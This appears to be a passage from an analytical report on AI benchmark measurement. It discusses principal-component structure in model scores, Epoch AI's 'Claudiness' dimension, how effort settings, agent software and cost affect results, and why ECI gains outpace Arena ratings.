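Researchers have also asked whether benchmarks measure separate abilities, using factor analysis and a related method, principal component analysis. In principal component analysis, the first component is the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. The second captures as much as possible of the remaining variation.

The first component's share of the variance differs between studies. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five tests of mathematics, code and knowledge. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis to 156 models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis and found one factor accounting for 75%. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%, but it also found that up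 to three components were larger than random data would produce.

The first component explains less of the variance in broader or less usual sets of tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts its share at about half for the data behind the ECI. *CogBattery* (2026), which gave models tasks based on human cognitive tests, found a share of only 39% and two dimensions worth keeping. The second dimension was not much stronger than chance would produce, and it disappeared when the analysis used only twelve key measures.

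In Epoch AI's analysis, the second component separates agent tasks from vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because five Claude models score highest on it, while five OpenAI models score lowest, with GPT-5 last. The component is only borderline significant, but later scores show the same pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude did better on software tests than their general ECI predicts. Claude's shortfall in mathematics had shrunk to less than a point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. An index with many agent tasks will therefore favour Anthropic somewhat, and one with more mathematics will favour OpenAI.

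A large first component is weaker evidence of a single ability than it looks, because newer models are better at nearly everything. Suppose scores on two skills both improve by 14 points a year, and individual models scatter independently around each trend with a standard deviation of 4 points. The correlation between the skills is 0.90 among models released evenly over three years, but only 0.20 among models from a single half-year. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own correlations, which have a median of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

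A large first component also doesn't mean that all skills have the same acceleration ratio. Suppose one skill gains 10 points in each of four years, while another gains 5 points a year for two years and then 15 a year for two years, so its growth rate triples. Scores measured at the start and after each year would still have a correlation of 0.97, and the first component would capture 98% of their variation. A factor analysis could therefore find one dominant ability in the ECI's data even if progress had sped up on only half of its tests.

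Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the dominant component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs many tasks, so a developer that raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same either way. The choice of tests affects measured growth more in a contingent world, because developers can speed up work on one skill and leave another alone. Epoch AI treats Claude's unusual profile as a little evidence for the contingent world.

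### Effort, tools and money

The same test can also measure different things, depending on how long a model may think, which tools it has and how much money the tester spends. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's results on version 5 of the Intelligence Index at five effort settings.

| Effort | Index score | Minutes per task | Output tokens for the whole index |
|---|---|---|---|
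| Low | 43 | 3.1 | 10.3 million |
| Medium (default) | 52 | 6.6 | 18.2 million |
| High | 55 | 8.0 | 25.6 million |
| Extra high | 55 | 9.4 | 32.3 million |
| Maximum | 57 | 19.2 | 54.3 million |

Raising effort from low to maximum adds 14 points, most of them between low and medium. Artificial Analysis puts the cost per task at $1.42 at low effort and $6.24 at maximum.

The 14 points equal roughly four to ten months of progress, depending on the conversion. GPT-6 Astra scores 57 on version 5 and 167 on the ECI, and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and 174, so 8 index points correspond to about 7 ECI points. At that rate, the 14 points equal about 12 ECI points, or ten months of growth at 14 ECI points a year, and the step from the default setting to the maximum equals about four months. This conversion rests on only two models and two editions of the ECI. At version 4.0's growth rate of 27 to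 45 points a year, 14 points equal four to six months. Either way, comparing an old model at maximum effort with a new one at low effort could hide a large part of a year's progress.

Effort affects chat votes much less than test scores. Claude Opus 4.6 has an Arena rating of 1,503 at high effort and 1,496 in its ordinary form, and Claude Opus 4.7 has the same 7-point gap. With that gap, the high-effort version would be expected to win 51% of votes against the ordinary one. If part of the progress since 2024 came from letting models think longer, that part would show up more in test scores than in chat votes.

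The ECI takes a model's highest score on each benchmark across all effort settings, which limits unfair comparisons but introduces a small upward bias. If five settings are equally good and each score has a random error of 2 percentage points, the best of the five will be about 2.3 points too high on average. On tests as steep as WeirdML or ARC-AGI, that corresponds to 0.4 to 1.2 ECI points near a score of 50%. Models with only one setting don't get this boost, so the ECI may slightly overstate growth as developers add more settings.

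More effort can't explain all the recent gains, however. According to OpenAI's own figures, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

The software that runs an agent also affects its score. Artificial Analysis's separate index of coding agents ran GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, and they scored 56% and 37% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Both models scored 3 points higher in the Intelligence Index, which used different software, so the measured progress between them was 19 points in each index.

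The tests differ most in how much each task costs to run. A typical Arena request to Gemini 4 Carbon costs about 5 cents. The June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that many coding benchmarks cap spending at $1 to $10 per task, while a single run of one of the largest MirrorCode tasks cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days. MirrorCode is now part of the ECI, and a model that becomes able to work productively for weeks can score higher on such a test without giving better answers in a short chat.

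### How much content can explain

From early February to mid-November 2026, the ECI frontier rose 17 points, from 156 to 173, while the best Arena rating rose 24 points. The line through the ten matched models has a slope of 4.5 Arena points per ECI point. As a rough estimate, the ECI rise should therefore have added about 76 points to the best Arena rating, about 52 more than it gained.

A bend in Arena's scale could account for some of the shortfall. If the slope halves towards the top, which the data from the ten models don't rule out, the expected gain would be 38 points, still 14 more than Arena recorded. The bend would then explain about three-quarters of the shortfall. Differences in content, including voters' tastes and the limited value of long reasoning in everyday chat, would explain the remaining quarter. Without a bend, content would have to explain the whole shortfall. The estimate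 of a quarter is especially uncertain because it mixes two editions of the ECI, and an error of two points in the ECI's growth would change the expected Arena gain by 9 points.

The content of the tests might also help explain why the ECI and datamager's restitched data conflict, since the conflict depends on GPT-5's position. When GPT-5 came out, the Intelligence Index consisted of exam questions, programming problems and long texts, with no agent tasks. Those tests suited GPT-5, judging by its place at the far end of Epoch AI's second component. Because its score was frozen, GPT-5 may have kept an advantage that GPT-5.6 Sol didn't get on the later, more agent-heavy tests, which would make growth after GPT-5 look too slow. Running GPT-5 on the agent tests used for GPT-5.6 Sol would show whether this accounts for the restitched index's 84-point departure from steady growth.
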